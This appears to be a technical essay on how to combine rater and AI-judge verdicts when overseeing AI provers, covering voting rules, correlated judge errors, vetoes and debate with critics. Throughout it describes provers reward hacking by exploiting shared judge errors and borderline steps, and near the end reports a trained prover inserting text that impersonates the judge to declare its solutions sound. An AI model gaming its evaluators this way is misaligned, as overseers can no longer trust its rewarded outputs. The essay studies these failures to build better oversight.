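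The limit applies to good arguments as well. Suppose an argument has four valid steps and each judge has an 80% chance of recognizing each one as valid. Only 41% of judges will accept the whole argument, and a panel of 25 that votes on the whole will pass it about 18% of the time. If the panel votes on each step instead, it will pass the argument more than 99% of the time. List shows that, with two premises, a large panel voting on the conclusion will accept a true one only if each judge is right about each premise more than about 71% of the time (the square root of one half). The same reasoning gives a threshold of 84% for four steps and 96% for 17 steps, the length of the longest tree in EntailmentBank. Whole-argument voting could therefore make an honest prover with a long argument look worse than a dishonest prover with a short one.

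*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) compares voting on the whole case with voting on each issue, using their rates of false acceptance and false rejection on questions with two issues. Any case that a majority accepts as a whole must also win on both issues, so voting on the whole never accepts more. If both errors are equally bad, voting by issue is better for every panel size and every level of skill above chance. If false acceptance is worse, the answer depends on how skilled the judges are. For a panel of three, with weight *w* on false acceptance and 1 − *w* on false rejection, voting by issue is better if each judge is right about each issue with a probability above *w*. If a false acceptance counts nine times as much as a false rejection, that threshold is 90%.

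Overseers of AI systems probably consider false acceptance the worse error, at least when much depends on the answer. They may also care about the reasons behind an answer. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, found that voting on the premises is clearly better for reaching the truth without any mistake along the way. If only the final answer matters, voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable.

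All these results assume that judges decide independently and that each is more likely right than wrong on every issue. The second assumption fails when most judges accept an invalid borderline step, so the theorems support step-by-step voting only against flaws that most judges would spot. If a prover has learned which flaws most judges miss, voting on the whole argument seems safer, because it at least counts the objections that different judges raise to different steps.

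If every rater gives a verdict on every step, an overseer can count the same verdicts both step by step and for the argument as a whole, and does not have to choose between the two methods in advance. An argument that passes step by step but fails as a whole is a good candidate for a closer look, and this check requires no further verdicts.

### Mistakes that all the raters make

No way of counting votes helps when the raters are all wrong together. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze panels of judges who give scores. Each score is the true quality of an answer plus an error, and in the simplest version judge *j* makes the error

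e(j) = c + u(j)

where c is the part that all judges share and u(j) is that judge's own. If these parts are independent of one another, the average error of J judges has the variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

and the judges' expected disagreement, measured as the spread of their scores around the panel's average, is

((J − 1)/J) × Var(u).

Adding judges shrinks Var(u)/J toward zero but leaves Var(c) unchanged. The shared part, c, does not appear in the formula for disagreement. Judges who agree closely may therefore all be right or all have made the same mistake, and the average may be accurate even when they disagree widely.

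Afrin and Shihab also prove that no statistic computed from the scores alone can reveal the error that the judges share. Suppose every judge gives the bridge argument 0.9. It may deserve that score, or it may deserve 0.2 and every judge overrated it by 0.7 because nobody noticed that the engineer signed only a cover sheet. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires information from outside the panel, such as an answer key or a telephone call to the engineer.

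The outside information can be misleading too. If the developer checks the panel against one stronger judge, random error in that judge's scores looks like an error shared by the whole panel. Two outside checks with unrelated errors would solve this, but they are hard to find where no program can verify the answer. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges that they had kept out of their panels. The two judges' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on school maths and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they leaned toward opposite preferences.

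Search makes shared error more harmful. If a system writes K candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it tends to keep one that the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab bound the average overstatement, apart from a fixed offset for each prompt, by √(2v log K), where v is essentially the variance of the panel's average error. Going from two candidates to 32 multiplies this bound by about 2.2. Approval training is a similar but longer search, although the bound doesn't cover training in which the prover and its judges keep adapting to each other.

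According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and colleagues showed in 2023 that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. A system trained against the combined models could still exploit errors that all of them shared. Combining models worked better when they already differed before being fine-tuned on preferences than when they differed only in the fine-tuning.

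Afrin and Shihab's own test also supports averaging. Five automated judges chose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school maths problems. Choosing by the panel's average gave a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than choosing by a single judge, and the average overrated the chosen answers less. None of the more elaborate weightings reliably led to better choices than the plain average. The model that wrote the attempts solved only 3% of the problems, so the test is weak evidence about strong provers.

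### How many judges a panel is worth

If judges' errors all have the same variance σ² and an average correlation r, the variance of a panel's average error is σ²(1 + (J − 1)r)/J. A panel of fully independent judges would have the same variance if its size were

J / (1 + (J − 1)r).

This is the *effective panel size*. It equals J when r = 0, and it equals 1 when r = 1, however many judges there are. As J grows, it approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

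*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven model families. The models judged 1,000 of the sentence pairs for which Nie and colleagues had collected 100 human labels each, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when its label differed from the most common human label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective size was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Even an unlimited number of models with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

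The correlation r between raters' errors can be large even if the raters never confer and have nothing special in common. Suppose half of the invalid steps in a test are plain errors that 5% of people accept, and the other half are borderline steps that 60% accept. Raters are chosen at random from the population and vote without conferring. If one rater accepts a step, it is probably a borderline one, so the next rater is more likely to accept it too. In this example r is about 0.34, and 25 raters are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones. The errors are correlated only because the same steps fool many people, and a prover trained for approval learns to produce those steps.

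Another limitation of the formula is that it uses only correlations between pairs of judges, which do not determine how often all the judges are wrong together. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time. If they are fully independent, all three are wrong on one item in eight. If instead the number of wrong judges is always odd, with the four possible patterns equally likely, all three are wrong on one item in four. If the number is always even, again with four equally likely patterns, they are never all wrong. Every pair of judges is independent in all three cases, so the effective size is 3 each time.

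Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in practice. On a set of 330 maths problems, 67 language models all failed on 5.2%, while a standard model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is based on 17 problems, so it is uncertain. Chen also points out that no vote or other way of choosing among the models' answers can be right when all of them are wrong.

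### Panels of language models

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because they are cheap. A panel of models from several companies can add little to a single model, because the models often make the same mistakes. In Kohli's test of nine models, the majority vote matched the most common human label on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model matched it on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

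Changing the prompt or the order of the labels made no real difference, but asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs of models, the two models came from different companies. On two other sets of pairs with 100 human labels, the average correlations were 0.354 and 0.328.

Some of the answers counted as wrong were arguably not errors. Nie and colleagues had chosen pairs on which people disagreed, so a model that sided with 45 people against 55 was marked wrong. Ambiguity is not the main explanation for the low effective size, however, because it rose only to 2.67 on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli's higher estimate for ten human raters, 5.8, doesn't show that people share fewer errors about what really follows from a text. The right answer in this test is whatever most people chose, so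 a mistake that most people make is not counted against them.

Asking one model several times is the cheapest way to form a panel and appears to be the worst. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model, and of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five verdicts are equivalent to 1.04 independent ones. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on a set of adversarial comparisons rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) report that majority votes by three small models added only 0.06 percentage points to accuracy once it was near 89%.

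Newer models and a very different design of judge have not fixed this. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. They collected 84 of its most confident errors on graded criteria, such as the quality of an essay or a dialogue reply. Three recent language models judging the same items gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. For more expensive models from the same three companies, the figure was 94.8%. Panels that pooled the judges' verdicts did not reliably beat the best single judge.

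On items that several people had rated, Jev made 72 confident errors, 62 of them where the raters had disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that this disagreement may explain why the other models repeated those errors. If language models tend to agree with each other on questions that divide people, a panel of them could unanimously accept a prover's borderline step that only 60% of people accept. The prover would then earn the full reward under both averaging and majority voting, and the verdicts would give no sign that the step was disputable.

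Kohli's results on judgments of entailment suggest a problem similar to the one with Rao and Callison-Burch's ratings of quality. Disagreement among the models on a pair had a correlation of only 0.30 with disagreement among people. A developer therefore could not rely on disagreement among model judges to find the steps on which human judges disagree.

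## Letting the strictest rater decide

Averages and majority votes can pass a step even when some raters object to it. A developer who finds that too permissive can defer to the strictest rater instead, but that could mean at least three different rules, which treat the bridge argument differently.

### Three rules with one name

A developer might rely only on the strictest judge available, which in the threshold model is the one with the highest threshold, t(j). This deals with leniency, but it leaves r(j, s), the effect of the judge's own reading of the sentences, and removes everyone who might have read them differently. A retired bridge inspector may be the toughest judge on "signed, so read" and still immediately accept "needed attention, so unsafe", because inspectors talk that way. A prover trained against this inspector would come to rely on such steps.

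The *strictest-rater rule* proper gives every panel member a veto, so a step passes only if all of them accept it. Whoever is strictest about a given step decides it, so a journalist can block the second bridge step and the inspector can block the first. The rule therefore handles differences in how raters read a step as well as differences in their thresholds, as long as someone on the panel has the relevant reading. It is also vulnerable to the momentary noise, e(j, s), since one tired rater can block a good step.

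Another rule is based on readings instead of raters. Supervaluationism, a philosophical theory of vague language, treats a vague sentence as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Similarly, a step in an argument would pass only if its conclusion follows on every reasonable reading. The conclusion of the fourth bridge step doesn't follow if "the firm" means the directors, so the step fails even if every rater took the phrase to mean any employee. Somebody has to list the readings, but the ambiguity study described earlier suggests that recognizing a reading is easier than thinking of one.

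Listing the possible readings of a step does little when the dispute isn't about meaning, as with "signed, so read". A developer could treat the standard as vague and require the step to pass on every reasonable meaning of "follows", but this would reject almost every step in ordinary language, because strict logical entailment is surely one of those meanings.

The veto column below assumes five judges drawn at random who vote without conferring, and it uses the invented acceptance rates from before.

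| Bridge step | One random judge accepts | Five judges all accept | Does it hold on every reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed for the report, so read it | 0.70 | 0.17 | The dispute is not about meaning |
| "Needed attention", so "unsafe" | 0.60 | 0.08 | No |
| Read this, so knew it | 0.90 | 0.59 | No, if "knew" requires belief |
| Engineer knew, so firm knew | 0.65 | 0.12 | No, if "the firm" means the directors |

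None of these rules catches an error that all the raters share. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) points out that language models can agree because they share a bias toward long, fluent or neatly formatted answers.

### What a veto costs valid arguments

Suppose that each of five raters independently accepts each valid step 98% of the time, and that an argument has ten steps, all valid. The argument passes only if all 50 verdicts are favorable, which has probability 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36, so nearly two-thirds of such valid arguments fail. An argument with three valid steps, about the average in EntailmentBank, would pass 74% of the time, and one with 17 would pass only 18% of the time.

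A rate of 98% may be too high. Nie and colleagues' screened raters got about 92% of the easy pairs right. At that rate, the ten-step argument would pass 1.5% of the time.

But raters probably don't make mistakes independently. For juries of language models, Yang and colleagues use a beta-binomial model, which lets the acceptance rate vary from item to item, so raters tend to make mistakes on the same items. With a correlation of 0.39, about what Kohli found between different models, five raters all accept a valid step with probability 0.95 instead of 0.90, and the ten-step argument passes about 58% of the time. The panel rejects fewer valid arguments because it is equivalent to a smaller number of independent raters, but for the same reason it will catch fewer flaws.

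Allowing one objection per step is an easy compromise. With independent raters, the valid ten-step argument passes 96% of the time, but a step that 60% of raters accept passes 34% of the time, up from 8%.

When any one judge can veto an argument, the rule does the most harm to honest arguments that need a borderline step. If half of all judges accept the step, a panel of five passes it about 3% of the time, whether or not the conclusion is true. The panel would almost always reject an investigator who correctly infers what people knew from what they signed.

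The veto does avoid the discursive dilemma, because if every rater accepts every step, then every rater accepts the argument.

### Training against a veto

In the earlier selection example, a single judge accepted clean arguments for true conclusions 95% of the time and arguments with a borderline step 50% of the time. If five judges each have a veto, those rates fall to 77% and 3%. One round of training would then cut wrong arguments with a borderline step from 5% of the prover's output to 0.7%, whereas with a single judge their share rose to 5.8%.

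This works because the prover has clean arguments to turn to. On questions where all its arguments are wrong, training can only favor some wrong arguments over others, and a veto makes it favor borderline steps over plain errors more strongly. One judge was ten times as likely to accept a borderline step as a plain error. Leaving shared errors aside, five judges are 100,000 times as likely to all accept it. After one round, almost every wrong argument would rest on a borderline step, compared with 53% under single verdicts, though the panel would still reject 97% of those arguments, far more than a single judge would.

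### Rejecting a proof at the first objection

Mathematics offers the best evidence on how a veto works in practice. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, have a language model check a proof several times and reject it if any check finds an error. The simplest version repeats the same check. The version that worked best checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, always with the full proof in view. The model stops checking a proof once it has found an error.

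The test used GPT-5-mini and 300 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, and counted only solutions with full marks as correct. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates above it in the table, so the 0.68 can be calculated from the other two figures in its column.

| | One check | Up to seven checks, any objection rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | 0.923 | 0.857 |
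| Flawed proofs rejected | about 0.68 | 0.842 |
| Balanced F1 | 0.780 | 0.849 |

With the strictest rater deciding, false acceptances fell by half and rejections of correct proofs nearly doubled. In an early test, majority voting over repeated checks hardly changed anything, because a majority rarely catches an error that most checks miss. If each of five independent checks has a 20% chance of detecting an error, a majority vote will reject the proof about 6% of the time, while a rule that lets any one check veto the proof will reject it about 67% of the time.

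Some of the rejected proofs that graders had marked correct were wrong. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 that GPT-5-mini had rejected and found critical errors in 10, minor errors in 6, and baseless objections in 4. With GPT-5 the counts were 9, 9 and 2. With the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of the 20 objections were baseless. The reviewers had designed the method and concentrated on these rejections, so the counts may make it look somewhat better than it is. They still suggest that a good part of a capable checker's apparent false rejections come from grading mistakes, while a weak checker's are mostly real.

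This probably carries over less well to steps with no agreed answer. A veto suits flaws that are hard to find but clear once someone points them out, such as a theorem applied without checking its conditions. With a borderline step, the objection is already obvious. If a rater vetoes "signed, so read" because people sometimes sign unread reports, no reviewer can classify that objection as critical or baseless. The veto then imposes the most demanding rater's standard on everyone without uncovering a hidden error.

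The minor errors are the closest thing in mathematics to a borderline step. Huang and colleagues say that whether such a slip counts as an error "depends entirely on subjective criteria". Their instructions tell the model to pass a proof with only minor, easily fixable problems, so the model has to decide what is minor on each check. Nearly half of GPT-5's 20 disputed rejections were of this kind, even though mathematics has much firmer standards than arguments about what a company knew.

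### How strict is the strictest rater?

A veto lets the strictest rater decide, and language models differ widely in how often they object. According to *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), the choice of model was the largest source of disagreement in ratings of sentiment and toxicity.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had three models audit the same 300 solutions to science problems for "solution hacking", which means reaching the right answer by guessing or searching instead of deriving it. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 26.4% of the solutions, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8% and GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. At least two auditors flagged 29.5%, and all three flagged 22.0%. These figures imply that at least one auditor flagged about 47%. Letting any one auditor veto a solution would therefore have rejected almost exactly what GPT-5.2 rejected alone.

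The strictest auditor was also the least accurate. After tightening the instructions, Ren and colleagues compared the auditors with experts on a separate set of labels. GPT-5.2 flagged 73% of the solutions and agreed poorly with the experts (a kappa of 0.20, compared with 0.53 for Gemini and 0.52 for Claude). The auditors were looking for shortcuts, which is a different task from checking steps, but the researchers also tried an ordinary step checker. It reported local slips in 53% of 117 solutions that were correct and free of shortcuts, so a rule that rejected every argument with a flagged step would have thrown out more than half of them.

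Elsewhere the judges are too lenient, and a partial veto helps. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to judge feedback that AI systems had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

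Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest single judge, caught 53.5% of the invalid items and accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so among 1,000 items this judge would catch about 40 of the 75 bad ones and reject about 150 good ones. The four-vote veto would catch 23 bad items and reject 42 good ones. Which is better depends on how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the right number of votes, and nobody has definitive labels for borderline steps.

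### Worst-case rewards

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried a similar rule in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models and used the lowest score as the reward. The aim was to prevent overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. The lowest score prevents this as long as at least one of the five models does not overrate the answer, whereas one badly mistaken model can pull up an average.

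Coste and colleagues labeled their training data with a larger reward model in place of human judgment, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. They saw no overoptimization when they picked by the lowest score, but picking by the average did lead to it when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score as the reward reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model removed it. They acknowledge that such a cautious reward can also hurt performance.

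Random flips resemble the mistakes of careless raters more than the disagreements of raters who read a sentence differently. The five reward models also learned from the same labels and differed only in their random seeds. The result therefore shows that a worst-case rule handles noise well, but it gives little evidence about borderline steps.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with real human preferences. Taking the lowest score did worse overall than the other ways of combining five reward models, although the differences were small and it slightly beat the average for smaller models on one task. They also note that reward models trained on comparisons can each add an arbitrary constant to all their scores for a given prompt, so the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest constant. They changed the training to prevent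 this. Human raters who score on a scale could cause the same problem, which is one reason to ask them for a yes or no instead. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case approach to a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model.

### Unanimous juries

When any rater can veto acceptance, the raters are like a jury that must be unanimous to convict, with acceptance in the place of conviction. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that, contrary to what most people assume, a unanimity rule can fail to keep convictions of the innocent rare when jurors vote strategically, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. In that case the others have presumably seen good evidence,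 so a juror with private doubts may vote to convict too.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose half of all steps are bad, each rater independently gets the right impression 80% of the time, and each wants to accept a step only if it is at least 90% likely to be good. If all raters report their impressions, a panel of five accepts 0.03% of bad steps and 33% of good ones. In equilibrium, where no rater gains by voting differently, a rater with a bad impression votes to accept about 18% of the time. The panel then accepts 0.46% of bad steps and 41% of good ones. With twelve raters in equilibrium, a rater with a bad impression votes to accept 58% of the time, and the panel accepts 0.69% of bad steps and 35% of good ones.

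The risk stays small in this example, and raters' second thoughts save some good steps from rejection. But the example assumes that raters' impressions are independent and mostly right, which is false for an invalid step that most people accept. The effect also occurs only if raters know the rule and care about the panel's decision. A developer can largely avoid the effect by having raters vote separately, paying them for each verdict and not telling them how the verdicts are combined.

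### Persuading the strictest voter

Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, study a persuader who designs the evidence shown to a group of voters and needs all of them to approve a project. The voters differ in how much they stand to lose from a bad project. When the project is either good for all of them or bad for all of them, the persuader does exactly as well as if the strictest voter were the only one, because the more lenient voters approve on any evidence that would satisfy the strictest.

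Let P be the prior probability that the project is good, and let L be the strictest voter's loss from a bad project, measured in units of the gain from a good one. The persuader's best plan gets every good project approved, and gets a bad one approved with probability

(P / (1 − P)) × (1 / L).

If 30% of projects are good, this is about 4.8% when L is 9 and 14% when L is 3. The formula doesn't include the number of voters, so adding voters helps only if one of them is stricter than all the current ones. This suggests that, for a panel of raters with the same aims, finding one demanding and competent judge may help more than doubling the panel.

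Rules that don't require unanimity do much worse in this model. If the persuader can privately tailor what each voter sees to the situation of all the voters, every project gets approved, good or bad. That result doesn't apply directly to raters of an argument, because they normally all read the same text. The model also assumes that voters know how the persuader chooses the evidence. Raters in approval training don't know what a prover has learned to write, so they are probably easier to persuade than the model's voters.

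### How a prover could adapt

Under a veto, claiming less may be the easiest way for a prover to win approval. In the bridge example, it could stop at "An engineer at the firm signed a report saying that a cable needed attention". No sensible rater would veto that, but it doesn't answer whether the firm knew.

Eisenstein and colleagues saw something like this in an experiment whose reward came from entailment models, which judged whether a source text supported its summary. As training went on, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. This happened with each reward model and with the ensemble. The ensemble they plotted averaged its members' scores, but taking the lowest score would probably not have helped, since all the members rewarded short summaries.

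Ren and colleagues produced a similar retreat using only instructions. Their strictest instructions told models to state a plan before solving a problem and to mark each key step as derived or guessed, and allowed them to abstain. Abstentions rose from 0% to 22.5%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts. In physics, however, that share fell from 26.7% to 20.9%, so models gave up on some problems they could have solved properly.

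Retreating to a weaker claim is often the honest response to weak evidence. It does harm when the prover could have supported the stronger claim, and the raters' verdicts won't show when that happens. Developers can at least make retreats visible by fixing the final claim in advance, so that the prover must argue that the firm knew, argue that it did not, or openly abstain.

Training could also shift the prover toward shared errors. In the earlier example, shared errors began as 1% of the wrong arguments and, with single verdicts, took four rounds of training to overtake borderline steps. With five independent judges and a veto, they make up 73% of the prover's wrong arguments after one round and 99% after two. At the start, the panel passes about 1.1% of wrong arguments and a single judge passes about 10%. After one round, the panel passes 58% and the single judge 34%. These figures are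 invented and cover only questions on which the prover has no good argument, and a prover that wins approval so rarely at first may learn slowly. Still, under the veto, shared errors are almost the only wrong arguments that win approval.

Unanimous approval may therefore mean less after training than before it. *When Consensus Acquits* examines this problem in courts whose judges may have been captured by an outside interest. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, which acquitted a defendant when every judge voted to convict. A developer who uses a veto should spend some of the budget for outside checks on the steps that no rater questioned. Rejecting all of those steps would be absurd, because clearly valid steps win unanimous approval too.

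## Critics who point at the weak step

Raters who vote separately never hear each other's objections. Suppose one of five raters remembers that inspectors write "needed attention" about peeling paint as well as about broken strands. That rater is outvoted under majority rule and decides the outcome under a veto rule, but either way the other four never learn what the objection was. A *critic*, a model or person whose task is to point out flaws in the prover's argument, shows the objection to all of them.

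### Missed gaps and known gaps

A critic can resolve a disagreement among judges about a hard step by describing a gap that some of them missed. Describing the gap in a borderline step changes little, because the judges already know about it.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) gives a good example of a missed gap. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters, one at a time and in order, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? A model assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and that the secretary would type it first. The order would then depend only on which of letters 1 to 7 are still in the pile, so the model answered 2⁷ = 128, and the judge agreed.

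But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may bring it during the afternoon. If *k* of letters 1 to 7 remain to be typed, letter 9 can go in any of *k* + 1 places in the order, or it may already be typed. Adding up the cases gives 704. Few people who heard this objection would still defend the step.

A small model separates the two kinds of split. Let *n* be the share of judges who notice a gap unprompted, and *m* the share who think it matters once they know about it. If noticing the gap and thinking it matters are independent, the acceptance rate is 1 − *nm* before a critic points out the gap and 1 − *m* afterwards. The figures below are invented.

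| Type of gap | Notice it (*n*) | Think it matters (*m*) | Accept before criticism | Accept after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Known | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Some of each | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

These three steps look the same in a poll taken before criticism, but a second poll afterwards can distinguish them. Dividing the rejection rate before criticism by the rate after it also gives an estimate of *n*. This works only if the critic is clear and honest and doesn't sway judges by its manner.

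In the bridge example, "signed, so read" is probably a known gap, since most people have signed something without reading it. "The engineer knew, so the firm knew" is probably partly a known gap and partly a missed one, because a quick reader may not stop to ask who counts as the firm. Missed gaps may be common, since they played a part in nearly all the false claims that Ought's judges accepted.

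### Challenge and repair

When people disagree about a known gap in an argument, they need either a standard for how much doubt is acceptable or a way to repair it. Suppose a critic challenges the second bridge step, from "needed attention" to "unsafe", because an inspector could also say that peeling paint "needed attention".

The prover can respond by adding a premise. If the firm's inspection manual reserves "needs attention" for defects that endanger traffic, for example, the prover can quote it. The conclusion then follows almost strictly, and judges who disagreed about what the phrase suggests can check the manual. The critic may challenge the new premise too, perhaps because the inspector was a contractor who had never seen the manual. Sometimes the best evidence will be that 9 of the inspector's last 12 uses of the phrase concerned dangerous defects. The step is then still borderline,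 but judges now disagree about a definite question, whether 75% is good enough, which a standard fixed in advance could settle.

Alternatively, the prover can weaken the conclusion to "the report said that the cable needed some kind of work", which hardly any judge would reject. But the later steps relied on the stronger version, so they have to change too, and the argument now ends with "the firm knew that the cable needed some kind of work". If the question was whether the firm knew about a danger, the repaired argument is sound but doesn't answer it.

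If the prover can do neither, the step fails, and so the argument fails too, but this doesn't show that the firm was ignorant. A judge limited to "yes" or "no" on the final claim has no good way to record this outcome, so a third verdict, "not shown", would help.

The closest measured parallel comes from programming tasks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe their earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks with automatic tests. Judges who read a debate wrongly endorsed programs at a rate of 90%, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues traced much of this to faulty tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates, so 1 to 10 January should give ten values, but the test required nine.

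Elasky and colleagues had language models review the tasks, and the most common problem was ambiguous instructions, with 552 cases. They repaired the wording or the tests of 768 tasks and dropped four because each had two reasonable readings that led to opposite verdicts and no small rewording would help. They say that ambiguous tasks had given critics "free wins", and that after the repairs a critic has to find a real defect in the program. This is the same remedy as quoting the manual, but it is easier to apply to a fixed set of tasks than to arguments that a prover writes anew each time.

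### How much a critic helps the judge

Research on AI critics began with flaws that people had missed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticize summaries of short texts. One text was a story about a quiet king that ended with the words "Minecraft Steve", and its summary described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the story takes place in a video game. People who could read such critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. When human writers had planted a flaw in a misleading summary, people with critiques found it 50% more often.

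Saunders and colleagues also compared the models' ability to recognize flawed answers with their ability to explain the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap was narrowing as models grew, so a critic's failure to identify a flaw is weak evidence that a step is sound. Elasky and colleagues credit McAleese and colleagues (2024) with a similar result for computer code, and note that such critics sometimes invent problems.

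Elasky and colleagues then tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge. They used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, all with checkable answers. In their *proposer-critic debate*, the prover gives an answer and defends it, and the critic chooses whether to agree or disagree. Both then speak for two rounds before the judge decides whether the answer is right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the prover defends its answer without a critic.

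The gains in the table are in macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores on right and wrong answers. Each pair of figures gives consultancy first and debate second.

| Prover and critic / judge | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong answers endorsed (% of all verdicts) | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | 14.0 | 16.0, 8.7 | 99%, 98% |
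| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 | 18.3, 8.3 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 | 27.7, 18.5 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | 1.4 | 13.5, 13.5 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | 13.3, 14.9 | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, where it cut endorsements of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points of all verdicts. The drop is larger as a share of wrong answers alone. In the first pairing, about 26% of the programs were wrong, and the judge endorsed roughly 61% of those wrong programs without debate and 33% with it.

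Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the answer alone, and the judge must check the criticism instead of summarizing it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The figures for checking come from a language model's review of transcripts, which no human verified.

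In one transcript from the gpt-oss pairing, the critic pointed out that the program gave the wrong answer for an input of 0, but the judge failed to check. The judge wrote a table stating that the program had a special rule for 0, although it had none, and endorsed the program with 99% confidence.

The critic's opening statement supplied nearly all the benefit. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time. Replies may still be useful for arguments in plain language, because the prover in these debates could defend a step but could not change its answer to repair one. Elasky and colleagues also found that the gain shrinks as the judge improves. With a judge as strong as the critic in the first pairing, debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

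Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal updated their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* in June to add competition maths, and debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject. In one of the new successes, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with a full debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it read the solution with no speeches, so debate did no more than undo the harm of one-sided advocacy.

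The post also reports that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. In the Qwen3.5-122B pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this gap is expected, because questions that fool the critic are probably harder in general. Elasky and colleagues still suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's opinion without checking it.

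### Training a prover against a critic

Approval training with no critic can raise acceptance without raising accuracy, as Wen and colleagues found with human judges. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent prevents this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that they never updated. They used the correct answers only to measure results.

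In the baseline, the judge read each solution eight times, and the prover's reward was the share of readings that accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played the critic, which saw the solution and wrote a short reply. The critic's reward was the share of votes that the prover lost.

The baseline prover soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Some of its methods had little to do with inference. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or an opponent, usually declaring the solution sound. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The baseline reached 72.6% and a model trained on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between them.

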